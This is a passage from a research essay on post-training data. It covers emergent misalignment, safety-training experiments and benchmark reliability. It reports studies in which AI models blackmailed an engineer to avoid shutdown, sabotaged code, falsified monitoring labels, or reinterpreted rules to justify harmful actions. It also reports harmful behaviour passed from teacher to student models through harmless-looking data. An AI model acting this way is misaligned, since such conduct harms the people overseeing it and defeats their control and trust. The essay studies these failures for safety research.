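OpenAI doesn't release intermediate copies of fine-tuned models, so the GPT-4o experiment cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of performance on the coding task. The same approach may not work for data closer to the test. When trained on the medical advice, no model could learn 90% of the task before misalignment appeared.

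In the workshop paper *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models, mostly Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, on several harmful datasets. Misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. The researchers tried several learning rate schedules to find one that would let the model learn the data equally well with less misalignment, but none made a meaningful difference.

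These results are compatible. A model can write insecure code reliably while its loss on the training examples is still falling, and misalignment may appear during that later period. One dataset can therefore look more dangerous than another just because the model has trained on it more thoroughly. To rank harmful datasets fairly, researchers would have to compare them at similar levels of learning, much as they need to tune the settings before comparing helpful ones.

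### Disputed mechanisms and a length artifact

Researchers agree less about what happens inside a misaligned model. Earlier work found that models misaligned by different datasets share an internal direction. This direction is calculated by subtracting the model's average activity on aligned answers from its average activity on misaligned ones. Li, Dai and colleagues found that only similar datasets produce a shared direction. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

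They then tried using these directions to repair the OLMo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A repair tested on one harmful dataset could therefore make a model trained on another more misaligned.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that differences in answer length can make misalignment look easier to reverse than it is. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the risky advice could misalign the model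 again.

They took this as evidence that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers had claimed. However, the length difference affected the recovery, the model had already become misaligned before it saw any safe answers, and the experiment used only one model. Together, the studies give strong evidence that narrow bad data can cause broad misalignment in several model families, but they don't support a single rate or a single mechanism.

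### Teaching a model why

Safety data meant to improve behavior raises the question of whether good examples from one setting will make a model behave well in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to fix a failure it had reported the year before. In fictional scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

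In the main experiments, researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and averaged the results of three tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The simplest approach was to train on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios using extra instructions, such as to be honest and respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to explain why the harmful action would be wrong.

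| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior only | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same approach with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

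The dataset in the last row looks quite different from the tests. A user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. This dataset worked as well as one 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on the advice dataset also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment of misaligned behavior.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behavior can work better than only showing it good behavior. The comparison between 15% and 3% supports this fairly well, because the model resists the temptation in every example of both datasets, and the researchers got similar results when they cut some of the datasets to exactly 8,000 examples each. But the extra instructions also changed what the responses emphasized, such as honesty and deference to people, so some of the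 improvement could come from those values rather than from explaining the reasons.

In this experiment, the quality of the responses in the advice data mattered far more than the quality of the prompts. In the last step of producing the data, a Claude model rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

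A low score on these tests doesn't rule out other failures. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI or coached whistleblowers. Training against blackmail alone could easily miss such problems. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

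### Varied safety data

Variety also helped in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but less than the introduction to the work implies. The original training tasks were mostly harmful requests in a simple chat. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' messages and added descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed to use, and longer, more varied instructions. They write in the introduction that this substantially reduced misalignment, but the effect they describe in the results is a small but significant increase in how quickly the model improved. The experiment can't show whether the instructions or the tools helped, because they were changed together.

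A theoretical argument suggests that variety could also make safety training last longer. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, analyze how a model's chance of responding well changes when it later trains on something else. Part of the change comes from the new data. The rest is a rebound that depends on the model's existing habits. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound at each token is proportional to

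$$-P_{+}\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; P_{-}\sum_i b_i^2$$

where $P_{+}$ is the probability that the full response will be aligned, $P_{-}$ is the probability that it won't, $a_i$ is the probability of token $i$ among aligned responses, and $b_i$ is its probability among misaligned ones. A negative value pushes the model toward worse behavior.

For example, suppose a model gives aligned responses 90% of the time and its misaligned responses are equally likely to start with any of ten words, so that $\sum b_i^2 = 0.1$. If its aligned responses are also equally likely to start with any of ten words, the rebound is $-0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.08$. If they are equally likely to start with either of two words, perhaps because the safety data taught only two stock refusals, $\sum a_i^2$ is 0.5 and the rebound is −0.44. By this measure, the narrower training would be over five times as easy to undo.

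Huang and colleagues report that the results of safety experiments with more and less varied data matched the theory's predictions. The theory assumes small updates and a fairly stable pattern of influence between examples, so it may not describe long training runs well. The theory also predicts that a model returns to good behavior faster the second time it trains on aligned data. Tests of that prediction need answers of similar length, because Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length can produce a misleadingly fast recovery.

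### Teaching principles through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that looks more like pretraining data than like chat transcripts. They had Claude write documents about its constitution, in forms such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AI characters who behave well. Training a base model on a large set of these before the usual chat data reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. (These percentages are for the blackmail test alone, so they aren't comparable with the averages in the table above.)

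The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents, and then trained all four with the same reinforcement learning. The versions that started better on tests of the constitution and of general alignment stayed better. But the reinforcement learning tasks were about avoiding harm. Training that rewards only correct mathematics or working code would be a harder test of whether the benefit lasts.

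*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), tests the same idea on open models. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their simplest experiment shows why documents might help. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before fine-tuning, they trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things.

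The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The same fine-tuning data therefore taught the two models different values, depending on their earlier training. This complicates judging a safety dataset on its own, though the example is artificial and uses one small model.

They then wrote a spec about self-preservation and tested whether Qwen models would harm people or leak company data to avoid being replaced. Training on documents and then fine-tuning on good conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, cut the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively. These figures are averages over four seeds, which makes them more reliable than most results in this area.

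The documents seemed to help less as fine-tuning data grew. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both approaches had nearly eliminated harmful actions by then, so the test could no longer show a difference between them. With the documents, Li, Wichers and colleagues needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for the same result, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents.

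Explaining the reasons for rules helped here too. Some models trained on five bare rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% when the spec added more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules. This agrees with Anthropic's finding on Claude, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because Kutasov and two other contributors to *Teaching Claude Why* also worked on this project.

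### A weaker result at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less encouraging results from a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents in which AI characters choose the good action, another on the same amount in which they choose the bad one, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and related questions, with no safety training.

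On multiple-choice questions similar to the training documents, the three copies of the model ranked in the expected order. In most chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model acted on its own, average scores did not differ significantly, but in the blackmail test the copy trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs.

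This doesn't refute Anthropic's results, because OpenAI used documents from an earlier academic study, which describe AIs choosing between actions and don't teach a particular model's principles. The experiment also left out the fine-tuning on good conversations that usually follows. Li, Wichers and colleagues had found that documents alone had a much smaller effect than documents and conversations together. OpenAI's reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may also have weakened the effect more than Anthropic's harmlessness training did. Testing this would require training the same model with each company's procedure, using the same documents.

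Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organizations may get different results with their own base models and training software, and call for replication across companies. Their controlled experiments used mid-sized and small Claude models. Anthropic has applied the methods to all its released models since Claude Opus 4.5 and saw improvements, but those models also changed in other ways.

### Harmless examples that cause harm

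Removing bad examples may not keep a model safe, because training on acceptable ones can also misalign it. Askin and colleagues studied one form of this, subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's bad behavior from harmless-looking data. They misaligned several copies of Llama 3.1 8B to act as teachers, then used each to train a fresh copy on harmless prompts, filtering out any harmful responses the teacher wrote. The teachers misbehaved on an average of 83% of test prompts, compared with 7% for the original model.

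How much misbehavior the students inherited from the teacher depended on both the training method and the prompts. Students that imitated the teacher's responses through SFT misbehaved on 58% of the prompts. Students that also learned the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token reached 72%. In a third method, the student wrote its own responses and the teacher only scored each token, but the rate was still 67%. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the rates were only 24% to 32% across the three methods, even though the students saw over six times as many examples.

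Training examples that are appropriate in one context can also lead to misaligned answers in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on sets of about 1,000 appropriate answers. One set contained advice to choose farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding, and the test questions were about fairness between men and women at work. Another contained advice to keep and share research data, and the test questions were about the private data of app users. A third contained descriptions of real dangers, such as animals leaping from cliffs, and the test questions were about human safety. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training.

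| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

The effect went in the same direction in all twelve cases, so it was more consistent than the effect of insecure code on models of this size. But Bakman and colleagues designed the test questions to resemble the training examples, and when they reworded the privacy questions, the rates fell, though the effect remained. They also found the effect using 391 ordinary examples from the Dolly dataset that compare several options and choose one, such as a question about which vehicle to avoid for fear of a flat tire. Models trained on these gave more misaligned answers to questions about groups of people, such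 as which job applicants to avoid, than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

The damage would be easy to miss, because the models gave misaligned answers to at most 2% of the questions from the original research on emergent misalignment. Adding general safety data didn't reliably help on the privacy task, even with four times as many safety examples as training examples. Adding 50 good answers about users' private data brought the rate back to its starting level. But to choose those examples, a developer has to know in advance which situation the model will confuse with its training data.

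## How the choice of benchmark changes the result

Those models looked safe on one set of questions and misaligned on another. Data meant to improve a model can also give better results on one benchmark and worse results on another. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested many published reasoning models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs per model on the AIME tests and three on the other benchmarks. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three models that other teams made from it by SFT, all with 7 billion parameters.

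| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| s1.1 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
| OpenThinker | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 | 37.9 | 55.6 |
| OpenThinker2 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 | 33.9 | 46.9 |

The OpenThoughts team's later, larger dataset, used to train OpenThinker2, looks 22.5 points better than its earlier one on AIME 2024 but 6.7 points worse on MATH500. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the team tuned its data to the benchmarks it reported. A scoring fault is also possible, since it is odd for a model to improve so much on hard competition problems while getting worse at easier ones.

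### What the benchmark rewards

Chat benchmarks scored by an AI judge can favor a dataset for its style. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared versions of Llama 3 8B trained with SFT on different public datasets. They used 19 benchmarks with known right answers and Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4.

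| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mixture | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |

The judge ranks the three datasets in the opposite order to the instruction-following and safety benchmarks. Adding DPO to the Magpie model raised its Arena score from 18.0 to 40.8. Its safety score rose by 5.0 points, but its world knowledge score fell by 1.8.

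To find out which qualities the judges rewarded, Feuer and colleagues asked four of them to grade answers on five qualities as well as overall. Across models, the overall grade had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. The correlation with style is so close to 1 that it may only mean the judges did not distinguish style from overall quality.

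A second experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the answers directly. They altered every answer from their top-scoring model in one respect and measured how much the score fell. Making the answers as short as possible lowered the score by 63%, although the model rewriting them was told to keep every factual claim. A sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%, while getting one important fact wrong in each answer lowered it by only 13%. By this measure, a dataset that teaches long, polite answers can score higher than one that teaches correct answers.

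The bias may explain some data lessons that rest on AI judges. When Feuer and colleagues compared many public SFT datasets, larger ones generally gave better results on the benchmarks with right answers, contrary to LIMA's lesson, but not on the Arena score. The datasets differed in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, but it fits the earlier finding that LIMA's examples teach style better than mathematics. Adjusting win rates for length, as AlpacaEval 2.0 does, only partly corrects the bias, because judges also react to tone.

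Other benchmarks penalize long answers. Models trained on the chatty examples that IFD selected did well on AlpacaEval and very badly on SQuAD. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on solutions by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and its answers became wordy like the larger model's. The share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. Counting those answers as failures made the study's most effective training data look the most harmful.

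### The error in a single score

Suppose a model trained on dataset A scores 52% on a benchmark of 500 questions, and one trained on dataset B scores 50%. The questions are a sample of all those the benchmark could have asked, so another 500 would give slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is

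$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 points for each model. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{2.2^2 + 2.2^2}$, or about 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for A's two-point lead would then run from about −4 to +8, so the experiment says very little about which dataset is better.

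The two scores aren't independent, however, because both models answered the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to A's lead. If $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right and $\delta$ is the difference in scores, then

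$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

| Questions that exactly one model gets right | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (about what independent models would give) | 3.2 points | 6.2 points |
| 25% | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |

Pairing only requires keeping the result for every question, but even in the most favorable row it isn't enough to establish a two-point lead. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the middle row is typical when scores are near 50%.

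Some of the remaining error arises because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Averaging several answers per question reduces this part of the error. In one example, Wang compares two versions of a model on a 500-task coding benchmark at several points in training. With pairing alone, the difference between their scores was 1.7 times its standard error, just short of significance. Also averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this ratio to 3.5. Miller calculates that, on a 198-question benchmark, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one would reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

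A model's benchmark results can change between runs even with random sampling turned off. Xu and colleagues ran an untrained model twice on 200 MATH500 problems, using the setting that should always produce its most likely answer. On the second run, it appeared to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. Most of these changes came from how the software processes requests in batches.

Averaging over repeated runs can't make up for having too few questions. If model A gets 52 of 100 questions right and model B gets 50, B could easily score higher on another 100, even if each model always answers a given question the same way. Miller estimates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference reliably, and AIME 2024 has 30. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a model's AIME score could vary by up to 15 points between runs with different seeds and by up to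 8 points between computer clusters. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

Published error bars can also be too narrow. Some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller calculated that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating better standard errors, two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

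### Chance in the training run

None of these corrections accounts for random variation between training runs. *Phantom Gains* tested a method that samples eight answers to each problem from the model, then trains it on the solutions that agree with its most common answer. Across three training seeds, accuracy on a set of 175 mathematics problems changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem at each evaluation, so answer sampling can explain little of this variation. The average change is 0.1 points, with a standard error of about 2, although the first run alone would have shown a four-point gain.

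They also used 60 AIME problems to compare sources of training solutions. All the models trained on solutions to problems from the same pool, with 220 to 251 examples in the first of three rounds.

| Solutions used for training | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, matching its most common answer | +3.3 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| The model's own, matching the correct answer | +1.8 | not run | not run |
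| gpt-oss-120b's, matching the correct answer | +13.0 | +14.7 | +15.8 |

Three seeds are enough to establish this data lesson for this model and benchmark, because the advantage of the larger model's solutions is several times the variation between seeds. They can't show whether checking the model's own solutions against the correct answers is better than relying on its most common answer.

Small safety tests can be just as misleading. In the same study, training appeared to lower the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on a test of ten harmful prompts, a difference of one prompt. The drop disappeared when the test used 50 prompts.

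*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book organized around failed training runs, describes a ranking that changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. With 36 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 8.3 percentage points. The book also describes a run in which the training reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Such reversals are probably more common than the literature suggests, since few researchers publish the comparisons they later had to withdraw.

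### Understated baselines

A reported gain can also come from scoring the starting model too low. Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with published scores for the same models before training, and found that most of the papers' scores were much lower. For example, Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% with better settings.

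| Reward | Final score reported by Shao and colleagues | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Wrong labels | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Coin tosses | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Boxed answers | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column mixes scores from two evaluations. Rewarding boxed answers appears to achieve nothing against the higher baseline, but the true gains are larger than the column shows if better settings would also raise the trained models' scores. To find out, researchers need to score the models the same way before and after training. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained weights and individual answers so that others can do this.

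Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models whose weights were public. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning on several benchmarks. In the re-test, the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, while their starting model scored 28.7%. None of the gains was significant. DeepScaleR, which began from the same model, still improved on it in the re-test, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. SFT on solutions from stronger models also brought large gains that mostly held up.

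A low starting score matters less in a comparison of two datasets with the same starting model and evaluation, because that comparison doesn't use the starting score. It matters for claims that a dataset is worth training on at all, or that a new way of using it beats ordinary SFT.

A baseline can be badly trained as well as badly scored. Several papers had reported that mixing SFT and reinforcement learning in one stage works better than doing SFT first and reinforcement learning second. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to bugs in the software used to train the SFT baselines. Training software often splits each batch into parts and adds up their gradients. In one widely used package, when a memory-saving option was on, only the first part's gradients reached the optimizer. A second bug weighted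 each part equally regardless of how much text it contained, so tokens in short examples could count for more than tokens in long ones.

Fixing both faults raised the SFT model's average from 48.3 to 54.0. Properly run SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B an average of 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. The 53.2 is a published score, which makes this lead less certain. When Limozin and colleagues re-ran another mixed method, it scored 3.8 points below its published average, a difference as large as the lead. On Llama 3.1 8B, the lead was 22.2 points, which is far too large for such differences to explain.

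The second fault could also distort a comparison of datasets. It changes how much each token counts depending on how example lengths vary, so it would affect two datasets differently if they had different mixes of long and short answers.

### Benchmarks that separate datasets reliably

Some benchmarks are much better than others at telling datasets apart. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to identify them in advance, using the 25 pretraining datasets from DataDecide. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. They divide each by the average score, then take the ratio:

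$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{(\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score})\,/\,\text{mean score}}{\text{standard deviation over final checkpoints}\,/\,\text{mean score}}$$

If the models' scores span 8 points and a single model's score typically moves by 0.5 points between checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 16. Measuring noise between checkpoints needs no extra training runs, and the result closely tracks the variation between seeds.

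The ratio of signal to noise was a good guide to whether small models would pick the right dataset for a larger one, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise was a good guide alone. The table shows the ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and how often 150-million-parameter models picked the better of two datasets. It also shows the effect of replacing the usual score with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

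| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Right choices, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Right choices, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| MBPP (coding) | 2.0 | 68% | 41.8 | 95% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 60% | 29.0 | 62% |

With the usual scoring, choosing a dataset by a small model's GSM8K score was no better than chance. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either: on SQuAD, the datasets can be easy to tell apart at both model sizes and still rank differently from one size to the other.

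Averaging the last few checkpoints raised the share of right choices on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Removing the noisiest parts of a benchmark also helped. Using only 16 of MMLU's subjects led to more right choices than using the full test. Many of the noisy subjects seem badly made. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

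These figures come from pretraining, but a post-training team could calculate a similar ratio by training on several datasets with a few seeds each. A benchmark that distinguishes between the models in one group may not do so in another. The scores of Li's training methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, so a team that had used only MATH would have seen almost no difference between the methods.

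The ratio also can't detect leaked questions, such as the MATH500 problems that Qwen models had memorized. Rewording the questions only partly solves this. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four models on test questions. The models gained 25 points on those questions and 19 points on rewordings they had never seen. Questions written after the model's training cutoff are safer.

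A benchmark can also have a high ratio without measuring the right thing. An AI judge that always scores longer answers higher can separate datasets widely and consistently, and adding more prompts and seeds would only make its ranking look more certain.

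## What this means for research taste

No team can re-test every published data result, so researchers need judgment, which they call research taste, to decide which ones are worth re-testing. Schulman (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, describes taste as the ability to choose the right problems and considers it more important than technical skill. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines it almost the same way, while *Two rules for good research taste* adds judging which papers to read. For post-training data, judging papers matters at least as much as choosing problems, because a team relies on other people's results whenever it picks a dataset.

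Schulman, who developed PPO, writes that taste comes from watching which ideas others build on and which they ignore as too complicated, too fragile or too small an improvement. But this feedback is slow. Olah says that properly testing an idea often takes months, and recommends also collecting feedback that is noisier but easier to get, such as seeing what happens when someone else tries an idea the researcher already had. Researchers can practice on data lessons by writing down a prediction of whether a result will hold on another model before they read the replication.

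### Which data results to believe

A data result is easiest to believe when the effect is large and appears on unrelated models. Correcting the labels in the BIRD database dataset substantially improved all five models that Zhu and Kang tested. A developer with a similar dataset can reasonably start fixing labels without repeating the experiment.

Other results are good enough to build on, but need testing along the way. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe how the Olmo 3 team adopted one of them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* had found that DPO can improve a model even when the preferred responses are fairly weak, if the rejected ones are clearly weaker. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model initially scored 76.0% on GSM8K. SFT on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama lowered its score to 70.3%, whereas DPO that preferred those answers to a 1-billion-parameter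 Llama's raised it to 81.5%. The developers of SmolLM3 arrived at a similar set-up.

The idea carried over, but the original experiments left out details that mattered in a full pipeline, such as how to mix prompts and how to handle answers in which the assistant calls itself ChatGPT or Qwen. Geng and Lambert also report that one SFT dataset gave worse results than another after SFT alone, but much better results after DPO. They give no scores for this, but the result is a good reason not to choose SFT data by the SFT model's scores when more training will follow.

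A result needs retesting if it rests on a small difference between single runs, or if the new setup differs from the old one in a way that has reversed similar results before. For example, a developer with a 1-billion-parameter model shouldn't assume that training on long solutions will help just because it helped a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Many cheap experiments or a few careful ones

Researchers disagree about how much to test before making a claim. Some favor running many low-compute experiments on one model, while others first want to test a second model family, tune the baselines and run several seeds.

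The best argument for small experiments is that most ideas fail. Suppose a group has 600 GPU-hours, each training run takes 10, and 10% of its ideas for better data would work. Comparing an idea with a baseline once takes two runs, so the group can test 30 ideas, about three of which would work. Using three seeds on each of two models takes 12 runs per idea, so the group can test only five ideas, with a 59% chance that none would work.

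Data lessons can also go out of date. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that post-training recipes changed more in the last year than in the three years before, as developers moved from a single sequence of steps to training several specialist models and merging them. A careful study of DPO data could appear after many of its readers have stopped using DPO the way the study did.

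The same 30 ideas, 3 of them good, can illustrate why careful experiments matter. If a single quick comparison approves 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, it will approve about 2.4 good ideas and 5.4 bad ones. A group that published every approved idea would be wrong more than two thirds of the time.

More seeds solve only part of this problem. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, write a measured score as

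$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score if researchers run the experiment as specified, $D$ is a persistent shift caused by doing something differently, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. Averaging over seeds reduces the effect of $\varepsilon$ but does nothing about $D$, so a software fault that weakens the baseline will weaken it with every seed. Seeds also can't show whether a result depends on the model, as the gains from spurious rewards largely did.

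Academic budgets allow careful work, at least on small models. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) prices an hour on an H100, a common data-center GPU, at $2. At that price, the cheap comparison above costs $40. A careful one could try three learning rates for each of two datasets on two models, then train three new seeds at the best rate for each pairing of dataset and model. Those 24 runs would cost $480. A university group could pay that for a result it wants to publish, but probably not for every idea. A single reinforcement learning run on a large model can cost far more.

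The group could also combine the two approaches. Testing 15 ideas at 20 GPU-hours each would use half of the 600 GPU-hours and leave about four candidates. The other half would cover tests of two of those candidates with three seeds on two models. Lambert denies that care slows researchers down. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs*, Lambert looks for junior researchers with "an obsession with backing up claims" and argues that fast iteration follows from this habit. That seems right when checking a claim explains why a result occurred, because the explanation helps with the next experiment.

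### What a check is worth

Suppose a team wants to use a published data lesson in a final training run of 5,000 GPU-hours, and checking it on a second model would take 50. (These numbers are also invented.) If the lesson fails 30% of the time and a failure wastes the whole run, the expected loss without a check is $0.3 \times 5{,}000 = 1{,}500$ GPU-hours. A check that catches a share $q$ of the failures is worth its cost if

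$$1{,}500\,q > 50, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \tfrac{1}{30}$$

Here, even a poor check would save more hours than it takes. The answer changes if a failure wastes fewer hours, as the next table shows for the same 50-hour check.

| Final run (GPU-hours) | Cost of a failure | Expected loss without a check | Share of failures the check must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | The whole run | 1,500 | 3% |
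| 5,000 | 5% of the run | 75 | 67% |
| 100 | The whole run | 30 | Cannot pay for itself |

The middle row may be more realistic than the first, because a model trained on the second-best dataset is usually still useful.

False alarms can matter more than the compute the check uses. Suppose the 5,000-hour run produces a result worth 15,000 GPU-hours if the lesson holds and nothing if it fails. The check catches 80% of failures, but it also rejects 20% of lessons that would have held. On average, it saves 1,200 GPU-hours by preventing bad runs and loses 1,400 by preventing good ones. The check itself takes another 50, so the team would do better by an average of 250 GPU-hours if it skipped the check and trained.

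The team would do even better if it checked again after a bad result. If it gives up only after bad results from two independent checks, it catches 64% of failures and wrongly rejects only 4% of good lessons. The average benefit is 960 GPU-hours, minus 280 for abandoned good runs and 69 for the checks, which leaves 611. The two checks need different sources of error, such as different model families, because repeating a flawed check would probably repeat its mistake.

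### Who pays for the check

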